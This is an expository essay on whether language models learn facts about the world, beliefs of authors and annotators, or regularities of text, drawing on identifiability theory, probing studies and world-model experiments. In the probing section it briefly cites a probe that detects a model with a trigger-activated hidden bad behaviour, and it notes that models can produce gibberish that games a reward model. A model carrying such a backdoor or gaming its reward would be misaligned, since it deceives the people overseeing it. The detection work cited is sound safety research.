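# Whose latent variables does a model learn: the world's, the annotators' or the text's?

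## What lies behind human text and labels

A latent variable is a quantity that helps produce a set of data but does not appear in it. When a doctor infers an infection from a high temperature, the temperature is the data and the infection is the latent variable. Perception works similarly. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what it would mean for a machine to learn human values, points out that eyes receive light, not trees or cars. People infer the trees and cars, and they infer other people's happiness from their faces, sometimes wrongly. Some things they infer, such as ghosts, may not exist.

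Language models learn from text that people wrote and from labels, which are judgements that people gave on examples. Text and labels describe things but don't contain them. A model that becomes good at predicting this data may therefore have learned latent variables, which could be facts about the world, facts about the people who wrote or labelled, or regularities in what people bother to write down. These often agree, but when they don't, it matters which of them the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned what people say about a medicine may not have learned whether the medicine works.

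### From the world to the corpus

The process that produces a training set starts with some state of the world. A *world variable* is a fact about the subject matter, such as where a city lies. An author learns about part of that state, often second-hand, and forms beliefs about it. The author also has goals, such as selling a product or winning an argument. These beliefs and goals, and the care the author takes over the text, are *author variables*.

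Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this part of the process as a small probabilistic model. A population supplies an author with beliefs B and desires D, the author forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p_agent,  I ~ p_intention(· | B, D),  U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

A corpus, the body of text on which developers train a model, contains only samples of U. The state of the world affects the text only through B, so false beliefs shape the text in the same way as true ones.

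*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) offers a more optimistic view of the same process. It treats each sentence as a sample that depends on the unobserved experience of a whole society, which would make a large corpus the output of a "collective world model". This proposal is theoretical, but it gives a reason to expect a lot of information about the world in text. The individual mistakes of millions of writers should partly cancel out, although the mistakes they share will not.

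Andreas grants that his model is a simplification, since moods also shape what people write and some text comes from automated processes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. For those pages, the "author" is at least partly an earlier model that learned from human text.

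Authors also leave out most of what they know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used word counts from roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Writers seldom need to say that people breathe, because everyone already knows it. Writers also prefer topics that interest their readers, such as plane crashes.

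A *text variable* is a regularity of the corpus itself, such as how often two words occur together or which facts go unmentioned. A bigger corpus does not remove these regularities, because the additional writers have the same habits. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, actually describe where objects stand relative to one another. The image-and-text models they tested did not become good at spatial reasoning or counting with more data. Changing the instructions given to caption writers worked better, with some instructions producing two to three times as many spatial and counting descriptions of the same pictures.

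But a model can learn facts that its training text rarely states. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked text-only models for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large ones can overcome some of this bias. Whether they can probably depends on whether other sentences imply the missing fact. Hardly anyone writes that people have two legs, but as Gordon and Van Durme observe, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes it.

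Whoever assembles the corpus then selects further from the available text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this step in *Olmo 3*, for a language model of the same name, and they published every stage of the model's development. They drew a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, and repeated some of the documents they rated higher in quality. A document can therefore appear in the mix more than once or not at all.

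Labels come from annotators, the last people in the process, who judge for a developer whether a statement is true, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two answers is better. They see the text but usually not the state of the world behind it. Their labels also depend on *annotator variables*, such as their beliefs, their patience and how they interpret the instructions. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, cites one developer's instructions, which counted "abusive, threatening, or offensive language" as harmful output, and objects that such judgements depend on who makes them.

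### What training does with the data

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives a probability for the whole text, which is why Resnik describes pretraining as matching the model's distribution over texts to the one that people produce. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p(next token), which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, whether or not the text is true.

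A model can in principle match the distribution without recovering the hidden process behind it. But Resnik would be shocked if models this good at the task had not captured important parts of that process. He adds that the process in people's heads includes stereotypes and misinformation as well as grammar and everyday physics, and that pretraining offers no basis for telling the stereotypes and misinformation from the rest.

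*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller set of examples with the desired answer or label. Often nobody can write down the one correct answer, so developers ask annotators which of several outputs they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores any output, and then use the scores to train the language model further. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained version, because without it the language model can end up writing gibberish that scores well. So even a reward model that fits the comparisons does not fully capture what the annotators like.

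According to Resnik, this stage replaces the biases of an enormous number of authors with those of far fewer annotators. That seems right for training on annotators' comparisons, but not for all current training. Ettinger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on mathematics and coding tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of it.

### A false claim that most people believe

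In an example with invented numbers, 60% of the people who write believe the false claim that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Believers write about it three times as often as the rest, and everyone writes what they believe. Out of 100 people, the 60 believers produce 180 texts about it and the other 40 people produce 40. A developer also draws five annotators at random from the same population, asks each whether the claim is true, and uses the majority answer as the label.

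| Source of the answer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World | none needed | the claim is false |
| Beliefs | given | 60% of people accept it |
| Texts | 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.4) = 1.8 / 2.2 | 82% of texts assert it |
| Labels | chance of 3, 4 or 5 yes votes: 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 | the majority accepts it 68% of the time |

Nobody in this example lies or labels carelessly. A model pretrained on these texts scores best by giving the assertion a probability of 82% whenever a text takes up the subject. If earlier sentences reveal something about the author, the best prediction rises or falls accordingly. It therefore helps the model to use a *persona*, the kind of speaker it infers from the context and continues as.

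Ten times as many texts would only give a more precise estimate of the 82%, and more annotators would make the label worse. With 101 annotators, the majority accepts the false claim about 98% of the time, because a large vote usually matches what most annotators believe. Someone who knew that believers write three times as often could work out how many people believe the claim, since dividing odds of 4.5 to 1 by three gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%. But the texts don't reveal that factor, because they would look the same if 82% of people believed the claim and everybody wrote equally often. This is a problem of identifiability (whether the data determine a hidden variable at all). Even if the 60% were recovered, it would not establish any fact about goldfish.

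A factor of three is plausible. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) cites Reddit data in which the 3.1% of accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment wrote 33.3% of all content. On average, these accounts each wrote about sixteen times as much as the others. This somewhat overstates how much toxic people write compared with others, because an account that posts often has more chances to post something severely toxic and be counted in the group.

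### Encoding, using and reporting

Asking which of these four answers a model "has learned" combines three separate questions: whether the model encodes a variable, whether it uses that variable and whether it reports it.

A model encodes a variable if its value can be read off the model's *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. The standard tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the linear form as

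ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, W and b are numbers that researchers fit on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUROC*: the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the examples used to fit it can be as generic as a yes or a no to "Are you doing something dangerous?"

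A good score can still mislead, because the probe may respond to something that accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, and a very flexible probe can fit noise. One check is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's flexibility may explain the result.

A model uses a variable if changing the encoded value changes the model's output. Encoding does not guarantee this. In a synthetic task in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance although the researchers had distributed it as random noise, unrelated to what the model had to do. Testing for use requires an intervention. Researchers can delete the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction w, replacing h with

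h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether the model's performance drops. They can also copy that part from one input into another and see whether the output follows. The deletion test is lopsided: a drop suggests that the model relied on the information (if the deletion removed nothing else), but the absence of a drop may only mean that the model carries a second copy elsewhere.

Andreas used a toy experiment to test whether a network encodes an author variable and uses it. His synthetic encyclopedia had three types of author: some believe one set of propositions, A, some believe another set, B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's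 starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network had therefore encoded an author variable that could steer its output. Nothing in the articles marked either set of propositions as true, so the probe result is evidence about how the network represents authors, not the world. Andreas says that real models do not infer their authors this cleanly.

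A model reports a variable when it gives the variable's value in answer to a question. Resnik argues that such answers need not be related to what the model represents internally. He cites 2024 experiments by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in flattering terms, such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but still showed prejudice based on dialect. Human feedback acts most directly on reports because annotators see the model's outputs.

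A model trained on enough biology could encode that the claim about goldfish is false and still assert it in 82% of its continuations of forum posts. If asked directly, it could give whichever answer the annotators had accepted. A probe might then be the only way to extract the fact about goldfish from the model, provided someone could tell that the probe had found that variable.

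## When data can tell two hidden variables apart

Nobody can check whether a probe has found the fact about goldfish or the popular belief about them unless something in the data separates the two. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, define identifiability formally. Whenever two settings of a model, θ and θ′, produce the same distribution over the data, they must be equivalent:

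p_θ = p_θ′  ⟹  θ ~ θ′

The sign "~" means that two settings differ only in ways that count as harmless, such as how the categories are numbered. If two settings differ in a way that matters but produce the same distribution, more data will never help to distinguish them, and a model that predicts perfectly could have learned either one.

### Different hidden variables, same data

This happens easily. Suppose each data point depends on two independent hidden quantities, u and v, which both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

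a = (u + v)/√2,  b = (u − v)/√2

The new quantities, a and b, are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and together they determine u and v. So a and b can produce every dataset that u and v can, with the same frequencies. If u were how well supported a claim is and v how popular it is, a would be a blend of the two, and no one could tell from the data that it was the wrong variable.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves a general version of this. No method can reliably recover separate hidden factors from unlabelled data alone without making assumptions about both the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the result holds even with infinitely many examples, though a learner may still happen to favour the right solution. A preference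 for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called an *inductive bias*.

Language models have the same problem. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, wanted to split a model's answers y to a problem x into a hidden choice of strategy z (such as proof by induction or by contradiction) and an answer that depends on the strategy:

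p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz

One way to satisfy this equation perfectly is for g to ignore z and always give the original model's answers. Standard training starts close to that solution and tends to stay there. Altabaa and Lafferty got useful strategies only after they changed the training objective to put more weight on the tokens the original model was unsure about. Strategies often diverge at those tokens.

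Extra structure in the data can also restore a unique solution. Suppose there are two hidden classes and some yes/no observations that are independent of each other within each class. The unknowns are the frequency of one class and, for each observation, the chance of a yes in each class. With two observations, there are five unknowns but the data supply only three independent frequencies. With three observations, there are seven of each. Equal counts don't guarantee a unique solution, but *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) builds on a theorem by Kruskal under which three suitable observations are enough, up to swapping the names of the classes. Methods for recovering true labels from several annotators rely on the same idea.

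Identifying the hidden classes depends mostly on the independence assumption. If three annotators have all read the same mistaken article, the class that best explains their agreement may be what the article claimed. The classes are also unlabeled, so someone could learn that statements fall into two kinds without learning which kind is true.

### What next-token prediction fixes

For next-token predictors there are more specific results. Marconato and colleagues treat a model as two functions: f turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, and g gives a list of numbers for each possible next token y. The probability of y is then proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Suppose two models assign identical probabilities to every token after every text. If their lists have the same length and at least one of the models makes use of every dimension, Marconato and colleagues show that

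f(x) = M f′(x)

for a single invertible matrix M. The two models then hold the same information in different coordinates. If neither model uses every dimension, this is guaranteed only for the parts of the lists that affect the probabilities, and the rest can differ in any way at all.

Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if certain linear properties hold in one model, they hold in every model with the same output distribution. One of their examples uses the question "Is the text written in English?" If a model has the relevant property, a linear probe on its representation of the text alone recovers the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give if the question followed the text.

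But the theorem defines the property by the model's answer to a question. If the question were "Is this claim true?", the probe would recover how likely "yes" is to come next, and for the claim about goldfish that could simply reflect what people tend to write. The theorem makes no assumption about where the text came from, so it can show how a model represents something but not whether that thing is a fact or a belief.

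It also requires the two distributions to be identical, not just close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models that have the same most likely token but arrange the tokens differently in space, so they rank the unlikely tokens differently. As the token vectors get longer, the unlikely tokens lose nearly all their probability in both models, so the gap between the two distributions shrinks towards zero while the internal arrangements stay as different as before. Something similar happens in practice with image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The classifiers performed about equally well but had clearly different representations. In their synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar representations, so scale may reduce the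 problem.

A model can also have a small loss and still be wrong about the corpus. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, study models that fill in missing words, and consider a corpus that mixes code and prose. Once the visible words show that a text is code, the overall share of code hardly affects the prediction. If training always leaves enough words visible, a model can be badly wrong about that share with an added loss that shrinks exponentially with the number of visible words.

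A next-token predictor does better because it also has to predict the opening of each document, but the extra loss from getting the proportion of authors wrong is still tiny. If 60% of documents come from one kind of author and the model gives that kind a probability of 50%, the extra loss is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats per document. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.) For a thousand-token document, that is 0.00002 nats per token.

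### Truth and popular belief on 1,000 questions

Suppose that truth and popular belief give different answers to only 1 question in 1,000. A developer draws 1,000 questions at random and labels all of them correctly. The probability that the sample contains no question on which the two differ is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

In that case the labels fit "answer truthfully" and "answer as most people would" equally well. With 3,000 questions the probability of this falls to 5%, so a large enough random sample will usually distinguish the two rules. But a model that has learned the wrong rule will still score 99.9% on a fresh random test, which would satisfy most developers.

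Mistakes in the labels make the two variables harder to tell apart. If 1% of labels are random slips, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten slips and one question on which the truthful and popular rules really disagree. Someone who had both rules written down could still learn a lot from that question, since a correct label on it is 99 times as likely under the truthful rule as under the popular one. But a network isn't given the two rules to compare during training. It might fit that label as an isolated exception, or not fit it at all, and keep following popular belief everywhere else.

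The problem is worse if the annotators share the popular belief, because their labels will then favour the wrong rule on every question where truth and popular belief differ. Picking twenty such questions would be far more efficient than random sampling. But someone would have to know which questions those are and what the right answers are, and there may be no such person for the questions that matter most.

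When the labels fit both rules, inductive bias decides which one the model learns. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence about the biases of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers ran five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs at each step into a single token, one of 432. Nothing about a token showed that it had parts. Tracking the combined state of all five processes takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each one separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

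The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so what it should believe about one process now depends on the others, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded again and recovered some of the lost information. Training therefore favored separate parts even when this made the networks' predictions worse.

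The length of training can also matter. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) gave small transformers inputs that combined a shade and a shape, with one label for each pairing of colour and shape. The label for red circles had no more in common with the label for red squares than with any other. Early in training, the networks still grouped the inputs by colour and by shape. With enough capacity and training time, this grouping faded until all the labels were about equally far apart.

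The five processes varied independently, and so did colour and shape. Neither experiment tested whether a network separates truth from popular belief, which agree 99.9% of the time in the example. A preference for independent parts therefore gives little reason to expect a network to represent the two separately.

### Why a good predictor tracks both

Pretraining gives a stronger reason to expect a model to represent both variables. Popular belief about goldfish memory helps predict what a forum post will say, while the facts help predict the results section of a study. A model trained to continue both kinds of text will predict them better if it represents both the belief and the facts.

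The theory of optimal prediction makes this precise. Suppose a process with several hidden states emits one token at each step. A *belief state*, η, is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer gives to the hidden states after reading the text so far. When a new token x arrives, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

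*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle and sees "01" can be sure that the next digit is the random one. After "10", two positions are equally likely, one where the next digit must be 0 and one where it must be 1. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. But after "01" the digit after next is certain to be 0, and after "10" it isn't. An observer who remembered only the 50% would therefore make worse predictions one step later. To predict as well as possible throughout, an observer has to keep every distinction that could affect its prediction of any later token.

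A transformer has access to the earlier text at every step, so it is less obvious that it must store its belief state at each position. Shai and colleagues therefore tested small transformers on processes whose belief states they could calculate exactly. In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and a linear regression on the network's activations recovered that fractal. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of beliefs and inputs, the regression's output collapsed to a point.

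Another process had 36 distinct belief states, many of which implied the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network represented distinctions that did not affect next-token probabilities. These distinctions were spread over several layers, so a probe on any single layer would have missed them.

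An ideal predictor tracks any hidden state that changes the probability of later text, whether that state is a fact about the world, a trait of the author or a habit of the corpus. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves a similar result for the next token. A model can discard information without raising its loss if, and only if, that information has no effect on the prediction. Pretraining therefore does not encourage a model to represent a fact that leaves no trace in text.

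The identifiability problem applies to this theory too, because infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the smallest such mechanism, which need not match the real one. If two facts always affected text in the same way, the smallest mechanism would combine them into a single variable.

A model that learns to track a hidden cause can also track it in cases left out of training. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained networks with 4,051 parameters on shuffled triplets of symbols, each with a "parent" and two "children" that usually matched it. If a child matches its parent 80% of the time, seeing one child gives odds of 4 to 1 that the parent has the same value. If two children agree, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and if they disagree,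 their evidence cancels out.

For one set of symbols, the networks were never trained to predict the parent after both children. Their predictions were still much closer to the Bayesian answer than a random baseline was, although the error was about ten times their overall error. Changing the internal representation of the evidence also shifted the predictions as Bayes' rule implies, so the networks were using that representation. But the parent often appeared in the training data as a symbol of its own, which made it easier to learn than a cause that nobody writes down.

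Even if a large model does track all these variables, separating them is difficult. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that, under certain assumptions, a language model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of many hidden concepts. The same representation can be unmixed in many ways, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active at a time. Their result also requires the text to determine the value of every concept almost completely. That assumption seems least plausible for variables about the author, such as whether a writer believes what they are writing.

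### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

The processes in these experiments generate strings of symbols that look nothing like language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got closer to real text by adding a hidden variable to the output of an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. He chose eight unrelated directions in the model's activations and, at every token, pushed the activations along one of them while the model wrote otherwise ordinary text. The active direction was the hidden state, and the eight states formed a ring. At each token the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average.

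This produced 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, only on this text. For comparison, he calculated the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew the ring and what Gemma would write under each of the eight directions. The observer's best guess at the current state was right 76.2% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible from the text alone.

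A linear probe on the student's best layer explained about half the variance in the observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49). The probe gave its highest value to the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The student had therefore learned a good deal about a variable that isn't named in any token.

Jerpelea also trained two control students. The first learned from text that Gemma wrote without any pushing. The probe recovered little of the observer's beliefs from this student, but it still identified the state more often than chance, presumably because the eight directions also occur in normal language. The second learned from text with the same eight directions, but the state could jump to any of the other seven instead of only to a neighbour. On the ring documents, this control reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.52.

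So a model can get most of the first student's score by recognising which direction is active, without knowing the ring. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 of R² to the student learning which states follow which. He checked this on the part of each document before the first change of state, where knowing the ring can't help, and the student and the second control did equally well there. This supports his explanation, but with only one student of each kind, some of the gap could be chance variation between training runs.

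He then asked whether the student arranged the states themselves in a ring. He averaged the activations for each state and plotted the eight averages, which appeared in exactly the right order, but this was partly an artefact. Just after the state changes, the activations may still partly reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. This moves each state's average towards those of its neighbours, which alone would be enough to place the averages in a circle.

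When Jerpelea kept only the tokens before the first change, the circle disappeared from the plot. He therefore searched the other dimensions for a plane in which the eight averages followed the ring, and found one that explained 38% of the variance between them. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders of eight items around a ring. For both controls, it ranked somewhere in the middle. This is strong evidence that the order of the states in the text shaped their arrangement inside the student, but the ring was not the main pattern there. Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the student used the arrangement to predict.

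It is also unclear how far these results extend to large models. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states of natural language would need more dimensions than a model has, so a real model must compress them, and nobody knows what it discards. A model could plausibly compress them by tracking parts separately, as if they were independent, but this loses information when the parts depend on one another. Jerpelea knew the planted variable in advance and could fit his probe to the exact beliefs of an ideal observer, which nobody can calculate for the truth of ordinary claims. His variable also had no close rival, so a harder test would plant two variables that agree 99.9% of the time and check whether the student distinguishes them.

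## Evidence that models learn facts about the world

Jerpelea deliberately planted his hidden variable, but the facts that ordinary text describes get into the text only through the people who write it. According to a well-known objection, no model could learn those facts from text alone.

### The dispute about form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known version of this objection (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They use *form* for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define *meaning* as a relation

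M ⊆ E × I

that pairs expressions (E) with the communicative intents (I) that people use them to convey. Those intents are about things outside language. A corpus contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text can teach a model the pairing.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies well, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. This works for small talk. But when the other person says that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. When Bender and Koller put the same question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

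Current models give sensible answers to such questions, so the thought experiment was wrong as a prediction about behaviour. The octopus had only two people to listen to, whereas a model trained on the web has read thousands of accounts of bears. Bender and Koller held that the amount of text did not matter. They also made a conceptual claim, that a model can answer well without connecting the word "bear" to bears. This is harder to refute, partly because it follows from their definition of meaning. But they accept that models learn an incomplete "reflection" of meaning, which leaves open how much that reflection contains about the things a text describes.

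The opposing argument is that text depends on the state of whatever it describes, so training a model to predict text rewards it for learning about that state. A model can make some progress by storing correlations between words, but there are far too many possible texts to cover them all this way. To improve further, it has to represent the state itself.

The claim that the model has to represent the state is the doubtful step in this argument. A network might instead learn many shortcuts that each work in some contexts. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* describes this alternative as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the text. Board games offer a clean way to test whether networks learn only such a list.

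### A board that the network never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so legality can depend on discs far from the move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", and the network was given neither the rules nor the board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memory can't explain this, because the network did almost as well when the researchers removed every game with one particular opening move from the training data. That excluded a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

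They then fitted probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for probes on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on that altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions.

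The Gradient compares the network to a crow that learns to call out legal moves after listening to people play near a window. If the crow had laid out seeds in the pattern of the board, that would suggest it used them to choose moves. If someone rearranged the seeds and the crow then called a move that was legal only in the new arrangement, it would be hard to deny that the crow relied on the seeds. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average error was 0.06. The network could not have learned the right answers for those boards by associating them with particular games.

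These probes were nonlinear. Linear ones got more than 20% of squares wrong, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black, white or empty". So a probe can fail even when the network has the information, because the researchers' labels don't match how the network encodes it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and found that all of them learned the board, with very similar features.

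This is strong evidence that predicting a sequence can lead a network to recover the hidden state behind it and use it. But unlike ordinary text, Othello transcripts leave nothing out, and every move is consistent with the real board. What a transcript implies about the board is therefore always true, so the experiment can't show what a network would learn from players who were often wrong about the board.

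### Cities and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of ordinary language models. They ran the names of places through each model, took the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, they found:

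| What the probe predicts | Names | R² | Error | Error with a whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Death years of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
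| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for each name is the share of other names whose predictions land closer to its true answer than its own prediction does. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

The last column addresses an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raise. The model might encode only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn each country's latitude from the training labels. It would then put every French town in the middle of France, and the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they fitted probes with one country left out at a time. The average error on the missing country more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to place the country in the right direction but at the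 wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, since the model could also encode regions that cross national borders. The date probes did much better, with little extra error even when a whole century or decade was left out.

They also found a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activation tracked release dates. When they fixed the activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. This shows that the model makes some use of the date it encodes, though they tested only a few examples.

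*World variable* seems the right name for what these probes recover, with two reservations. Patterns of word co-occurrence, which are a text variable, already contain a good deal of geography. And most of the place labels came from DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia, so those probes measure agreement with Wikipedia. That makes no practical difference for the position of Los Angeles, but it could matter a lot for a claim that most writers get wrong.

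### Separating the model's work from the probe's

A probe is also trained on labels, so it can be hard to tell how much of a good score comes from what the probe learned rather than from the model. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, designed an experiment to measure this. A simulated robot moved around an 8×8 grid. Each of a million training texts gave the starting grid, the final grid and a program of 6 to 10 actions such as "move" and "turn right", but never the grids in between. Inferring those grids would help a model predict the actions. If the robot is one square short of its destination, for instance, the last action is probably "move".

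Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on these texts and fitted probes for the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock after each action. A flexible probe might succeed by finding the list of actions in the activations and working out the position itself. So they invented a second set of rules, in which "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move forward and "move" makes it turn right. They calculated where the robot would have been under these rules and fitted new probes to the results. Both tasks are equally hard given only the list of actions, so if the probes for the real rules do better, the difference must come from what the model learned.

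The probes for the real rules scored higher than those for the invented rules in all four kinds of test, but the size of the advantage had little to do with the raw score. For steps 6 to 10, which appeared as final grids in some of the model's training texts, the most flexible probe scored about 51%, 15 points higher than for the invented rules. For steps outside that range it scored about 58%, but this was only 7 points higher. Judged by raw scores alone, the model would seem to contain more information about the steps outside that range, even though it contributed less to the probe's score there.

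Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does, could not learn to run one. Jin and Rinard's texts did show what the programs did, by including the starting and final grids, so on this view the model succeeded because its training data contained more than form. That seems right, but ordinary text is also full of instructions paired with their results, such as recipes followed by complaints about how the dish turned out. If descriptions of results count as a link to the world, much of the dispute disappears.

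The method needs a second set of rules, which limits its use in practice. Researchers can easily decide that "turn right" means left, but it's hard to say what people would have written if a drug had had the opposite effect.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

An intervention can show that a network uses a variable for the task it was trained on, but not whether the network will rely on the same variable when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this with an *inductive bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tune a model on a small, made-up dataset in which the labels depend only on the true state, and see how the model labels new inputs. Then they start again with another dataset. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test doesn't use the model's activations.

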